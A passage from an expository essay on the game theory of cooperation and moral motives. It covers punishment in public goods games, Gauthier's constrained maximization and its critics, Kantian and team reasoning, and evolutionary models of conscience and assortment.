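For example, suppose a group of four has 20 tokens each and r = 0.4. If everyone contributes everything, each earns 32. If one member keeps all 20 tokens, that member earns 44 and the others earn 24. Suppose one of the others has an envy weight of 1, and removing one token from someone else costs 0.1 tokens. This person can spend 2.2 tokens to remove 22.2 from the free rider, leaving both with 21.8. The punisher prefers this to earning 24 while the free rider earns 44. A selfish member who foresees the punishment will contribute, since 32 is more than 21.8, so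 no one is punished.

Fehr and Schmidt call such people conditionally cooperative enforcers. Suppose that n′ of the n members are enforcers and the rest are selfish. Full contribution by everyone is an equilibrium if the enforcers have enough guilt to contribute themselves (r + h ≥ 1) and the cost c of taking away one unit satisfies

c < e / [(n − 1)(1 + e) − (n′ − 1)(e + h)]

A single enforcer with an envy weight of 1 can secure full contributions in a group of four if c is below 1/6. On the lake, one such crew would be enough if it could impose a $100 loss on an overfishing crew for less than $5.56. With five such crews whose guilt weights are 0.8, each could pay up to about $9.26 to impose a $100 loss.

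In the game without punishment, envy makes people less willing to contribute alongside free riders, so those most upset by exploitation can be the first to stop. When players can punish each other, the same people can make everybody contribute, because their envy makes the threat against free riders credible.

The formula shows only that full contribution can be an equilibrium. Contributing nothing is also an equilibrium with the same people and the same cost of punishment. Fehr and Schmidt expect people to settle on full contribution because it is best for the group and treats everyone alike. This is plausible, but it assumes something about how people coordinate that doesn't follow from their motives.

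### Experiments with punishment

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) had groups of four play ten rounds with punishment and ten without, again with 20 tokens each and a return of 0.4. A member could give each of the others up to ten punishment points, and each point took away a tenth of what the target had earned in that round. One point cost the punisher 1 token, and ten points cost 30. Some groups stayed together, while others changed every round. Players couldn't link anyone's contributions from one round to the next, so they couldn't build individual reputations.

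Without punishment, between 53% and 75% of people contributed nothing in the final round. With punishment, groups kept average contributions at between 50% and 95% of what people had. In groups that stayed together and could punish, 82.5% of people contributed everything in the final round, even though a purely selfish person would have had no reason to punish anyone then.

The further free riders fell below the group's standard, the more heavily others punished them, and cooperators reported strong anger at them. *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), by the same two economists, concludes that such emotions are the immediate cause of the punishment. In these games, anger and envy lead people to enforce a fair rule, though they aren't usually considered moral motives.

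A threat that people seldom carry out has much less effect. In Sousa's (2010) public goods experiment with uncertain enforcement, punishment could not sustain cooperation when free riders usually escaped it.

### What punishment costs

Higher contributions don't always leave a group better off, because punishment reduces the payoffs of both the punisher and the target. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) tested 360 versions of the game on 7,100 people. The versions varied in 14 ways, including group size, number of rounds, whether members could talk, and the cost of punishing. Each version with punishment was paired with an otherwise identical version without it.

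In the larger set of versions, punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% but lowered efficiency from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everyone contributes fully. The effect on efficiency varied widely. Punishment cut it by 44% in some settings and raised it by 43% in others. When the researchers repeated 20 new pairs of games 8 to 12 times each, the effects ranged from a 44% loss to a 29% gain.

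Whether members could talk to each other was more than three times as important as any other feature for predicting how well a group with punishment would do. Longer games made punishment more worthwhile only if members could talk. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that talking lets members agree on what they expect and who will punish, so they need to punish less often.

Surprisingly, the damage a punisher could do per coin spent hardly helped to predict the result, although this is the crucial number in Fehr and Schmidt's formula. Alsobay and colleagues acknowledge that their statistical model may have missed its effect. Alternatively, most groups may have had someone willing to punish at any price tested, and groups may have differed in whether these punishers targeted the right people.

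Punishment can go wrong when it provokes retaliation. Alsobay and colleagues found that punishment was less effective in long games with communication when members could see what earnings and punishments the others received. They suggest that people who see free riders earning more may lose the will to punish, or that punishers may fear revenge, but they can't tell from their experiment which explanation is right.

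Some people also punish those who contribute more than they do, which Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter called antisocial punishment in 2008. Neither selfishness nor inequality aversion can explain this in a single round. A selfish person wouldn't pay to punish, and an inequality-averse person wouldn't want to take money from someone who already has less. Fehr and Schmidt's formula assumes that everyone outside the group of enforcers is selfish. A few spiteful or vengeful members could prevent cooperation by making contributing costly, using the same punishment rules that let a moral minority enforce it.

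### Judging others by the rule one follows

People can also punish by refusing to cooperate, which requires no sacrifice in a Prisoner's Dilemma because defecting gives the higher payoff anyway. But observers may not be able to tell someone who refuses to help a cheat from someone who cheats. Theories of indirect reciprocity, in which people help those who have helped others, address this by specifying how observers judge what they see.

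In *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*, Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026) examined 1,048,576 "moral systems", each made up of two rules. The first determines how a player acts, based on their own reputation and their partner's. The second determines whether a player is judged good or bad, based on both players' reputations and actions. Everyone in the population follows the same system and knows everyone's reputation. For each system, they calculated how often people cooperate and whether a rare individual who acted differently would earn more.

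With small error rates, 1,024 systems were both highly cooperative and highly stable. In all of them, a person in good standing cooperates with good partners and defects against bad ones. Observers judge as good exactly those who followed this acting rule, provided that the partner followed it too. Peña and colleagues call such systems consistent. A simpler norm that condemns every defection is not consistent, because a person who rightly defects against a bad partner loses their good standing.

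In 256 of these systems, people in bad standing cooperate with everyone to make amends. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a selfish person who exploits a good partner under such a system gets 5 but loses their good standing. To regain it, they have to cooperate with a partner who defects against them, which gives them 0. Their total over the two rounds is 5, compared with 6 if they had cooperated in both. If they never make amends, they usually get 1 per round from then on. Other people's moral judgment thus gives a selfish person a material reason to cooperate, and those who punish them by defecting get 5 rather than 3.

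As errors become very rare, these 256 systems are the only highly cooperative ones that remain stable in every Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and assurance game in which mutual cooperation gives the highest total payoff. Consistency is less important in the Prisoner's Dilemma alone, where eight systems known from earlier research are also stable, six of them inconsistent.

Peña and colleagues consider rare deviants in a population that already shares such a system, and they hold the judging rule fixed. Their calculation therefore doesn't show that a moral minority could establish the system. If people disagreed about who was good, a selfish person might lose much less by cheating.

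### Who decides the outcome

Moral people have most influence when they can make a selfish person's payoff depend on how that person behaves. Two players who meet repeatedly can do this by withdrawing cooperation, which affects only the partner. In a public goods game, withdrawing cooperation hurts every member, and one more defection by a selfish person may hardly change what the others do. Punishing individuals makes a selfish person's payoff depend on their own behaviour again, as long as enough of the punishment falls on free riders.

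The table uses the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 and the ten-boat lake. It assumes that conditional cooperators in the longer games return cooperation even in the last round, and that the crews' moral motive is inequality aversion.

| Rules | What selfish people do |
|---|---|
| Two players, one round, both move at once | Defect at any moral share |
| Two players, one round, one moves first | Cooperate when moving first if x ≥ 1/3 |
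| Two players, two rounds | Can all cooperate in the first round if x ≥ 1/2 |
| Two players, three rounds | Can all cooperate in the first round if x ≥ 3/8 |
| Ten boats, one season, no punishment | Overfish, and two selfish crews are enough to make everyone overfish |
| Ten boats, one season, cheap punishment | Can all keep to the limit if even one crew is a strong enough enforcer |

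## Whether a rational agent would choose to become moral

Selfish people often gain by cooperating with conditional cooperators for a while. A selfish person might wonder whether going further and becoming moral would also be beneficial. The philosopher David Gauthier thought it would. In *Morals by agreement*, he defends the traditional idea that morality limits the pursuit of self-interest, and tries to show that self-interested people have reason to accept the limit.

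### The constrained maximizer

Gauthier's straightforward maximizers always do what is best for them given what they expect others to do, so they defect in any one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Constrained maximizers work out which joint plan everyone would have agreed to if they could have bargained and signed binding contracts. They do their part if they are confident enough that the others will do theirs. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the plan is for both players to cooperate. Sugden explains in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation* that the agreement can be purely hypothetical, so two people who have never spoken can act on it.

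Someone who gets a large enough bonus from mutual cooperation would rather cooperate with a cooperator than defect and get 5, whereas a constrained maximizer would still prefer the 5 but cooperates anyway.

If everyone can see which kind of person they have met, two constrained maximizers cooperate and get 3 each, while players in every other pairing defect and get 1 each. A constrained maximizer therefore never does worse than a straightforward one, and does better when meeting another constrained maximizer. Gauthier concludes that a rational person would choose this disposition, and that acting on it is rational too.

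### How readable people need to be

Gauthier describes real people as translucent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but sometimes get them wrong. Let x be the share of constrained maximizers in the population. Let p be the chance that two constrained maximizers who meet recognize each other and cooperate, and let q be the chance that a constrained maximizer who meets a straightforward maximizer misjudges that person and is exploited. In all other cases both players defect.

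The condition is simplest if T = 1 and S = 0. Dividing the usual payoffs by 5 gives R = 0.6 and P = 0.2. The two dispositions then earn, on average:

constrained: P + xp(R − P) − (1 − x)qP

straightforward: P + xq(1 − P)

Both start from P, the payoff for mutual defection. Constrained maximizers gain R − P when they recognize each other and lose P when a defector fools them. Straightforward maximizers gain 1 − P when they fool a constrained one. Being constrained therefore pays if

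p/q > (1 − P)/(R − P) + (1 − x)P/(x(R − P))

With the usual payoffs, the first term on the right is 2, so even if almost everyone is a constrained maximizer, mutual recognition has to be more than twice as likely as exploitation. The other term reflects the losses from meeting defectors and rises as constrained maximizers become rarer.

| Share of constrained maximizers, x | p/q must exceed |
|---|---|
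| 0.9 | 2.06 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.25 | 3.5 |
| 0.1 | 6.5 |

Two constrained maximizers recognize each other only if both judge correctly. If each is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, p, the probability of mutual recognition, is only 0.64. When x is 1/2, q must then be below about 0.26.

Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, adds the possibility of accidental exploitation, in which one constrained maximizer recognizes another and cooperates, but the other fails to recognize the first and defects. With these payoffs, such accidents help constrained maximizers on average, because the two players get 5 between them instead of the 2 they would get if both defected. Counting the accidents raises the limit on q in this example from about 0.26 to 0.35.

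### Faking a disposition

Ken Binmore rejects Gauthier's argument because it assumes that people can commit themselves to a disposition and that others can detect it, and he doubts both assumptions. He adds that if people could do these things, they would be playing a larger game in which they first choose a visible disposition, and cooperation in that game would not show that it is rational to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma itself.

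Sugden replies to the charge that Gauthier contradicts the logic of game theory. He argues that it is not true by definition that rational players defect when the payoffs represent what a person would choose if nobody else's choice affected the result. One still has to show that cooperating is rational, but nobody can rule it out in advance.

The doubt about reading people is harder to answer. Gauthier's condition doesn't require people to be perfectly readable, but as Sugden notes, Gauthier has only informal speculation about how translucent people are, and how many are already constrained maximizers, to show that they meet it. If half are, the condition requires mutual recognition to be 2.5 times as likely as exploitation, and people will practise looking trustworthy when they profit from it.

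Parfit, in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, says it would be better still to appear trustworthy while remaining self-interested. Gauthier at first replied that people are too translucent to manage this. He later gave up that claim and argued that the benefits of being able to promise sincerely outweigh what one loses by keeping promises one could have broken safely. Parfit asks what those benefits could be for someone who can get away with insincerity. His objection seems right, and it means Gauthier's argument works only for people who are bad at deception.

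### When everyone is choosing a disposition

Franssen's main objection is that Gauthier's argument applies to one rational person entering a population of people who simply follow rules. He finds that two rational people choosing dispositions will both choose constraint only under very demanding assumptions.

The difficulty is already visible in Gauthier's condition, which takes x as given. Suppose p = 0.75 and q = 0.25, and Row and Column each choose a disposition before they meet. Their average payoffs on the usual scale are:

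| Choice of disposition | Column: constrained | Column: straightforward |
|---|---|---|
| Row: constrained | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.75, 2 |
| Row: straightforward | 2, 0.75 | 1, 1 |

This is an assurance game. Row gains by becoming constrained only if there is more than a 1/3 chance that Column will too. If each expects the other to remain straightforward, both are right to remain straightforward.

Gauthier might answer with his 1975 principle that, when one of a game's equilibria is better for everyone than the others, rational players should each do their part in it. Here, both players would become constrained. But Sugden argues that this principle doesn't follow from individual maximization, because it specifies what the players should do together, while a maximizer wants to know what to do given what the other will do. If so, Row and Column must already reason cooperatively in order to choose the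 cooperative disposition.

Sobel (1993), in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, also objects that Gauthier has each person treat other people's dispositions as fixed, although those dispositions may depend on that person's own. This can make constraint more attractive. In Sobel's three-person example, Row and Column are constrained maximizers and Level always defects. Row and Column get 3 each by cooperating. If Row became a straightforward maximizer, Column would get only 1 by cooperating alone and so would defect too, leaving Row with 2. Row therefore does better as a constrained maximizer, even though Level benefits from Row and Column's cooperation. Gauthier had thought that cooperative arrangements would fail unless they excluded people like Level.

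### Rational irrationality

Even if people benefit from being disposed to constrain their pursuit of self-interest, it may not be rational to act on that disposition. Gauthier holds that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that is good for the person to have. Parfit replies that acting on a disposition can be irrational even when it was rational to give oneself that disposition.

In one of his examples, two people live on a desert island and can read each other's dispositions. One has a bomb and tries to enslave the other by repeatedly threatening to set it off. The other manages to become someone who ignores all threats, the only way to stay free. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to blow them both up unless the other person hands over a coconut. On Gauthier's original view, it is rational to refuse and die.

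Gauthier at first accepted this. He later held that acting on a disposition is rational only while the agent still has reason to believe that acquiring it made their life go better. Parfit then changed the example so that ignoring threats once saved this person's life, and a rescue party has just landed on the beach. Acquiring the disposition was good for this person overall, but dying now over a coconut would be absurd.

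Gauthier could say instead that acting on a disposition is rational only if it is in one's interest to have it at that moment. This would deal with the coconut case, but he would lose his argument about promises. Being trustworthy helps when people are deciding whether to make an agreement with you. But once they have done their part, if you could break your promise quickly and in secret, you would do better without the disposition.

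Parfit's other main case comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber, who knows what the drug does, sees that threats are now useless. Taking the drug was rational, but while it lasts, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier's view implies that burning them is rational too, since it results from a state that was good for him to be in.

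Gauthier argues that people can't consistently accept a policy and reject the actions it requires. Parfit answers that the policy requires only the disposition. In his example, the robber would have left even if the man had burned nothing, so the burning is an unwelcome side effect of the disposition.

Gauthier also argued that people who believe his theory of rationality will do better than people who believe the standard one. But a belief can be useful and false, as in Gauthier's own example of a demon who rewards people for false beliefs about rationality. Parfit concludes that Gauthier could show, at most, that the rationality of acting morally is a useful illusion.

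These objections seem decisive against the idea that a good disposition makes every resulting act rational. But they don't refute the claim that a self-interested person would be better off as a constrained maximizer, since two people with the useful illusion still get a payoff of 3 each.

### The compliance problem

Duncan Macintosh argues, however, that rational people would not keep the disposition long enough to cooperate. Suppose Row and Column show each other that they are constrained maximizers, and Column then chooses before Row. Until Column chooses, Row's disposition is valuable because it can persuade Column to cooperate. Afterwards, its only effect is to make Row accept 3 when Row could have had 5. By Gauthier's own test, the best disposition for Row is then straightforward maximization. Column can foresee that Row will change disposition, and so defects.

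Macintosh (1991), in *Preference's Progress*, considers several ways of restating Gauthier's principle to avoid this result. For example, Gauthier could say that an act is rational if it expresses the disposition that is best overall. Macintosh replies that "best overall" can only mean best from now on, and that the best disposition changes once Column has chosen.

Row could solve the problem by acquiring a disposition to cooperate that Row can't drop. Column would then have good reason to cooperate. But Macintosh (1989), in *Two Gauthiers?*, argues that this leaves Gauthier with a dilemma. If the disposition is a mechanism that makes Row cooperate against Row's own preferences, Row isn't cooperating freely or rationally. If it is a new preference for cooperating, Row is doing what Row now most wants, and nothing constrains Row.

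The compliance problem is serious for ideally rational agents who can change their dispositions at any moment, but ordinary people are less flexible. Someone brought up to keep promises probably can't stop caring about them just long enough to profit from breaking one, so others have good reason to rely on that person. Parfit is still right that being unable to act otherwise doesn't make an act rational.

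### Replacing the preferences

Macintosh's solution is to accept that the disposition is a new preference. On this view, a rational person facing a Prisoner's Dilemma should adopt whichever preferences would best serve their present ones, then maximize as usual. They should keep their present preferences only if no others would do more to satisfy them. Ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma preferences fail this test because two people who keep them get 1 each, when other preferences could have brought them 3 each.

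Macintosh thinks Sen's rankings, the obvious replacements, fail too. Suppose Row considers adopting the other-regarding ranking, which leads to cooperation whatever Column does. By Row's present preferences, this would be a mistake whether or not Column does the same. If Column keeps the ordinary preferences, Column will exploit Row. If Column becomes other-regarding, Row would do better not to change, and to exploit Column.

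Row could keep the ordinary preferences and resolve to act on the other-regarding ranking only with people who have made the same resolution. This guards against exploitation, but the compliance problem returns. After Column has chosen, Row still wants the payoff of 5 and gains nothing more from the resolution.

The assurance ranking does better. Someone who has it defects against known defectors, so adopting it doesn't invite exploitation. If the players can see each other's choices, either can bring about mutual cooperation by cooperating first. Macintosh objects that such a person would also cooperate with someone who cooperates unconditionally, even though exploiting them would be better by the original preferences. He also objects that the ranking becomes circular when choices are secret, because each player wants to cooperate only if the other will, and neither has a reason to go first.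 In his example, the four outcomes are worth 40, 30, 20 and 10 to a person with the assurance ranking. If the other player is equally likely to cooperate or defect, both choices have an expected value of 25.

Altruism, too, can benefit a rational agent if it doesn't lead them to cooperate with defectors. *Angels and devils on our shoulders* (Gouri Suresh and Studtmann, 2025) describes a model by Julio Rotemberg in which people choose how altruistic to be in order to maximize their own material payoffs. Suppose each player can see the other's altruism weight. With payoffs of 5, 4, 2 and 0, a weight of 0.5 produces the assurance ranking, so an altruist still defects against a selfish player and loses nothing, but may get 4 instead of 2 against another altruist. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the same weight makes a person cooperate even with a defector, so a selfish player would defect and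 leave the altruist with 0 rather than 1.

### The ranking Macintosh proposes

Macintosh wants preferences that lead a person to cooperate only with those who would not cooperate otherwise. He assumes that people know each other's preferences, though perhaps not each other's choices, and proposes this order:

| Rank | What the person prefers |
|---|---|
| 1 | To defect against anyone who has defected or probably will, and against anyone who cooperates or defects unconditionally |
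| 2 | That both cooperate |
| 3 | To cooperate with people who choose as if ranks 1 and 2 were their own top preferences, unless they will probably defect |
| 4 | To exploit such people |
| 5 | To cooperate while the other defects |

Suppose Row and Column both have this ranking and choose in secret. Row has no reason to think that Column will defect, and Column is not an unconditional cooperator or defector, so rank 1 doesn't apply. Row would satisfy rank 3 and probably rank 2 by cooperating, but could satisfy only rank 4 by defecting, so Row cooperates. Column reasons the same way. Macintosh says this avoids the circularity because Row responds to Column's preferences, which Row knows, and not to Column's choice.

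The ranking solves the compliance problem. After Column has cooperated, Row no longer wants the payoff of 5 from defecting more than mutual cooperation, so Row has no motive to change back.

It is less clear that Macintosh's ranking avoids the circularity. If Row expects Column to defect, then under rank 1 Row should defect. If Column expects Row to defect, Column should defect too, and both expectations come true. So mutual defection is still an equilibrium, as in the assurance game. Macintosh included the exception for likely defectors to protect people from partners who fail to act on their preferences. Without it, Row would have a reason to cooperate whatever Row expected, but would also have to cooperate with someone who was clearly about to defect.

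The ranking also relies on strong assumptions about the other player, who must have suitable preferences and be able to see Row's. People who can fake preferences are as much of a threat here as they are to constrained maximizers.

Sobel rejects the test itself. He thinks a preference is rational if it would survive full reflection on the thing one wants, leaving aside the effects of wanting it. Someone might know that only people who don't want wealth become wealthy, and still reasonably want it. Such a person may have a good reason to get rid of the desire, but that doesn't make the desire irrational. Macintosh admits that it is unclear whether people can change their preferences at will, and how getting what they originally wanted can satisfy them once they no longer want it.

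Macintosh's account also faces a moral objection. He argues that his agents become moral because they come to care about cooperating for its own sake. Yet their top preference includes exploiting people who always cooperate. As Sugden describes constrained maximizers, they would cooperate with such people, since they are certain to do their part. A self-interested agent would have more reason to choose Macintosh's version, which most people would consider less moral.

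### Kantian optimization

Other theorists keep the material payoffs and people's concern for them, but change how people choose. The economist John Roemer's Kantian optimizers consider only the outcomes in which everyone acts alike, and pick the best of these. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they compare 3 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection, so they cooperate. A person with a Kantian weight of 1 would also cooperate, but because of what they value rather than how they reason.

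If players can randomize, a Kantian optimizer picks the probability of cooperating that would be best if both used it. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, that probability is 1. If the payoff for defecting against a cooperator were 10 instead of 5, it would be 2/3, because the players would gain more when only one of them cooperated than they would lose when both defected. Each would get about 3.67 on average, compared with 3 if both always cooperated.

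*Universalizing and The We*, by Paul Studtmann and Shyam Gouri Suresh, reports Roemer's proof that Kantian optimizers reach Pareto-efficient outcomes in all monotone games. These are games in which each player always gains, or always loses, when the others do more of something, such as fishing. The efficient result depends on everyone being a Kantian optimizer. A lone Kantian optimizer cooperates with a defector and gets 0, because the method is the same whoever the other player is.

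The proof therefore shows that a group would do well if all its members were Kantian optimizers, but it doesn't give a selfish person a reason to become one. Someone who did so in secret would lose at least 1 point in every Prisoner's Dilemma, whatever the other player did.

### Team reasoning

Team reasoning starts from the question "What should we do?" Sugden illustrates it with two footballers. One is about to pass, and both must decide at once whether to go left or right. They have a 10% chance of scoring if both go left, an 11% chance if both go right, and no chance if they go different ways. Although right looks like the obvious choice, each player, reasoning individually, should choose it only if they expect the other to, and the other is in the same position. A team reasoner works out that the pair does best if both go right, and then does their part.

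This would lead two people with assurance preferences, or with Macintosh's ranking, to mutual cooperation.

A team's choice in a Prisoner's Dilemma depends on its goal. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a team that wants the highest total will have both members cooperate, for a total of 6. If the payoff for defecting against a cooperator were 10 instead of 5, the same team would want one member to cooperate and the other to defect. Sugden describes Gauthier's theory as a version of team reasoning in which the plan comes from a bargain between self-interested people. Nobody bargaining in that way would agree to get 0, at least not without an equal chance of getting 10.

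People may not know whether the other player sees the two of them as a team. Michael Bacharach, who developed a theory of team reasoning alongside Sugden's, used ω (omega) for the probability that a player does. Suppose players who don't see the two as a team defect. With the original payoffs, a team reasoner who wants the highest total should cooperate even if ω is small, because one player's cooperation raises the total from 2 to 5. But in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3.5, 3, 2 and 0, one player cooperating alone lowers the total from 4 to 3.5, so team reasoners should cooperate only if ω is above 1/3.

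Gauthier's constrained maximizer wants assurance that the other player will do their part, while a team reasoner who cares only about the total may accept being exploited if that is best for the pair. Either one benefits from mutual cooperation only if the other player reasons in a compatible way, and neither theory explains why a selfish person would come to see a stranger as a teammate. *Universalizing and The We* notes that Bacharach was dissatisfied with treating ω as given and tried without success to explain it.

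### Deciding whether to universalize

In *Universalizing and The We*, Studtmann and Gouri Suresh try to fill this gap by making moral reasoning one of the player's choices. Each player decides whether to cooperate or defect and also whether to universalize. A player who universalizes receives a psychic payoff equal to what they would have got if the other player had done the same. The material payoffs don't change.

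A universalizer who cooperates gets a psychic payoff of 3 even if the other player exploits them, which the paper compares to the peace of mind that comes with forgiveness. A universalizer who defects gets 1 even after exploiting someone, which resembles guilt. It follows that nobody will universalize and defect. Cooperating without universalizing is never better than cooperating with it. That leaves two options worth considering:

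| Psychic payoffs | Column universalizes and cooperates | Column defects without universalizing |
|---|---|---|
| Row universalizes and cooperates | 3, 3 | 3, 5 |
| Row defects without universalizing | 5, 3 | 1, 1 |

This is a form of Chicken, so there are two equilibria in which one player cooperates and the other defects. Studtmann and Gouri Suresh set these aside because a moral rule should be the same for everyone. In the remaining equilibrium both players cooperate with the same probability u, which makes the two options equally good: 3 = 5u + 1(1 − u). In general

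u = (R − P)/(T − P)

which is 1/2 here. People cooperate more when mutual cooperation brings a larger gain over mutual defection, and less when the temptation to defect is greater. The rule brings an average psychic payoff of 3, as much as two people who always cooperate would get, but the material results vary:

| Partner | Material payoff to someone who follows the rule | Partner's material payoff |
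|---|---|---|
| Someone who also follows it | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Someone who always cooperates | 4 | 1.5 |
| Someone who always defects | 0.5 | 3 |

Players have to assume that the other player will follow the same rule, but they don't need to recognize each other or trust each other's promises. Against someone who always defects, following the rule lowers a player's score by half a point on average.

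Studtmann and Gouri Suresh think the rule reflects how heavily serious harm to others weighs on people's consciences. But the formula does not include S, the payoff to a player who cooperates while the other defects. If S were −100, players would still defect half the time and get an average material payoff of −22.75 each, far worse than if both always defected.

Their 2025 paper generalizes the model so that people can choose between other moral principles. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player chooses between selfishness, valuing only their own material payoff, and empathy, valuing only the other player's. Cooperating out of empathy is then worth 3 if the other player cooperates and 5 if the other defects. Defecting out of selfishness is worth 5 if the other cooperates and 1 if the other defects. With these payoffs, each player cooperates with probability 2/3 in the symmetric equilibrium.

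The result depends on treating a point for the other player, valued empathetically, as equal to a point for oneself, valued selfishly. If points valued empathetically counted double, everyone would always cooperate. Gouri Suresh and Studtmann accept that people need a common scale for comparing moral principles, and say that this scale depends on "higher-order considerations" outside the model, such as culture, evolution and the relationship between the players. Their agents choose whether to be moral, but they already care enough about morality for it to compete with self-interest.

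## Whether moral motives survive when material success decides

Most people inherit their moral motives or learn them from their parents and others around them, rather than choosing them. A motive can become more common if the people who have it do well materially, because they raise more children or because others imitate them. If they do badly, the motive can die out, even if they value it highly.

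In 1992, the economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced the indirect evolutionary approach to modelling this. People choose whatever gives them the highest utility, moral concerns included, but only their material payoffs determine how common their preferences become. For example, a conditional cooperator with a bonus of m = 3 gets a utility of 6 from mutual cooperation, but only the material payoff of 3 affects how common their preferences become. Behaviour adjusts quickly and preferences change slowly, so at every stage people play an equilibrium that fits their current preferences.

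O'Connor (2019), in *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology*, attributes human moral psychology to biological evolution, cultural evolution and individual learning. The indirect approach can represent biological evolution if the payoffs stand for offspring, or cultural evolution if they stand for influence over what others learn.

### Hidden motives and random meetings

Suppose people meet at random, play the Prisoner's Dilemma once with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and can't tell who is moral. If a share x of them are conditional cooperators who all cooperate, each cooperator earns 3x on average. A selfish person earns 5x + 1(1 − x) = 1 + 4x, which is 1 + x more, so the moral share falls.

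The result doesn't depend on these numbers. If nobody can see anyone's motives, a selfish person can behave like a moral one, get the same treatment from others, and still defect whenever that leaves them better off. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) describes it as a common conclusion in the literature that selfish people do at least as well as anyone else when people meet at random and preferences are hidden.

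The words "at least" leave some room for moral preferences. With m = 3, conditional cooperators stop cooperating once their share of the population falls below x* = 1/2. From then on everyone defects and earns 1, so the moral share stops falling. Up to half the population can therefore go on preferring mutual cooperation without acting on it. But altruists with a weight above 2/3 cooperate however few of them are left, so their share shrinks until they are gone.

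Letting one player move first hurts conditional cooperators in the long run. They cooperate even when moral players make up a smaller share of the population, and selfish second movers then exploit them. With m = 3, the moral share can fall to 1/6 before conditional cooperators stop cooperating as first movers.

The four-week experiment on repeated dilemmas is consistent with this, since the resilient cooperators usually earned less than the other players. If pay had decided who stayed, fewer resilient cooperators would have remained each week.

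### A conscience that others can see

The economist Robert Frank asked in 1987 whether a selfish person who could choose their own utility function would want one with a conscience. He argued that a conscience can leave a person materially better off because it commits them to honoring others' trust, provided that others can tell, at least roughly, who has one. This resembles Gauthier's argument about readable dispositions, but it avoids the dispute over whether acting on such a disposition is rational, because a conscience can spread as long as its material gains exceed its losses.

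If everyone can see everyone's type, conditional cooperators cooperate with each other and defect against the selfish. They earn 3x + 1(1 − x), or 1 + 2x, while selfish people earn 1, so the moral share x grows however small it starts. This works only if others can see that the willingness to cooperate is *conditional*. A visible altruist who cooperates with everyone still earns only 3x, because selfish people take advantage.

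Less pleasant motives can spread in the same way. *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives* (Güth, 1995) showed that people who want to harm those who have harmed them can be more successful than people who don't. Retaliating cannot undo the damage, but others are less likely to harm someone they know will retaliate.

But looking trustworthy also becomes profitable. In a population of conditional cooperators who trust anyone with an honest manner, a selfish person who learns that manner earns 5 while everyone else earns 3. Frank recognized this problem, and Ao and Wu report that Robson and Samuelson extended it in 2011 to signals that can themselves evolve. Any signal that works then attracts mimics, who make it less informative, and the result may be an endless cycle of new signals and new mimics.

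How bad this is depends on how many points a mimic loses by faking the signal. Suppose the loss is k points per meeting, and everyone either has a conscience or fakes one. If a share x are honest, each honest person earns 3x and each mimic earns 1 + 4x − k. When k is more than 2, mimics always earn less. When k is 1.6, the two groups earn the same if 60% are honest, and the population settles there, because mimics earn more above that share and less below it. When k is less than 1.5, mimics spread until fewer than half the population is honest, and conditional cooperators with m = 3 then stop trusting the signal.

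So a visible conscience can survive alongside fakes, as long as faking substantially reduces the faker's payoff. Other theorists have tried to explain why it might. In a 2014 model by Ed Hopkins, which Ao and Wu describe, altruistic behaviour is itself the signal. Altruists give up some of their own payoff but attract better partners. Heller and Mohlin let the ability to deceive evolve together with preferences. Nobody has measured how much faking takes from the faker in the units of a Prisoner's Dilemma, so the effect Frank argues for is possible, but its size is unknown.

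### Meeting one's own kind

Moral people can also do well without anyone recognizing them, if they meet each other more often than they would by chance. Assortment, σ, measures this tendency as the chance that a cooperator meets a cooperator minus the chance that a defector meets one. One can picture each person as meeting someone of their own type with probability σ and otherwise meeting a random member of the population.

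When a population of defectors contains a few cooperators, the defectors almost always meet each other and earn 1. A cooperator meets another cooperator with probability σ and otherwise meets a defector, so it earns 3σ on average. Cooperators therefore spread if σ is greater than 1/3.

Suppose a few defectors enter a population of cooperators, who earn 3. A defector meets another defector with probability σ and a cooperator otherwise, so it earns σ + 5(1 − σ) = 5 − 4σ on average. Defectors therefore earn less than cooperators if σ is greater than 1/2. If σ is between 1/3 and 1/2, the two types coexist. At σ = 0.4, for example, the population settles at one third cooperators.

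The numbers 1/3 and 1/2 are also the Kantian weights at which a person who has to choose outright will cooperate with a defector and with a cooperator. This is no coincidence, and it is the key to the main result of Alger and Weibull. Rare newcomers who behave in some new way meet the existing population with probability 1 − σ and each other with probability σ. Their average payoff is therefore

(1 − σ) × payoff against the existing population + σ × payoff if both behave the new way

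That is the utility of a person whose Kantian weight κ equals σ. People with this weight already behave in the way that would earn a newcomer the most, so a newcomer who behaves differently will earn less. Alger and Weibull conclude that the stable Kantian weight equals the assortment. They also show that a type with a single settled way of behaving will lose out if it behaves differently from a person with κ = σ, as long as the possible newcomers include someone committed to the more successful behaviour.

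The thresholds shift if people can randomize. Some cooperation then appears once σ is above 1/4, and full cooperation is stable only if σ is at least 2/3. At σ = 0.3, for example, rare newcomers who always cooperate earn only 0.9 among defectors, but those who cooperate one time in five earn about 1.03 and spread. Below 1/4, the stable Kantian always defects, so a selfish person, who also always defects, survives just as well.

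### Where assortment comes from

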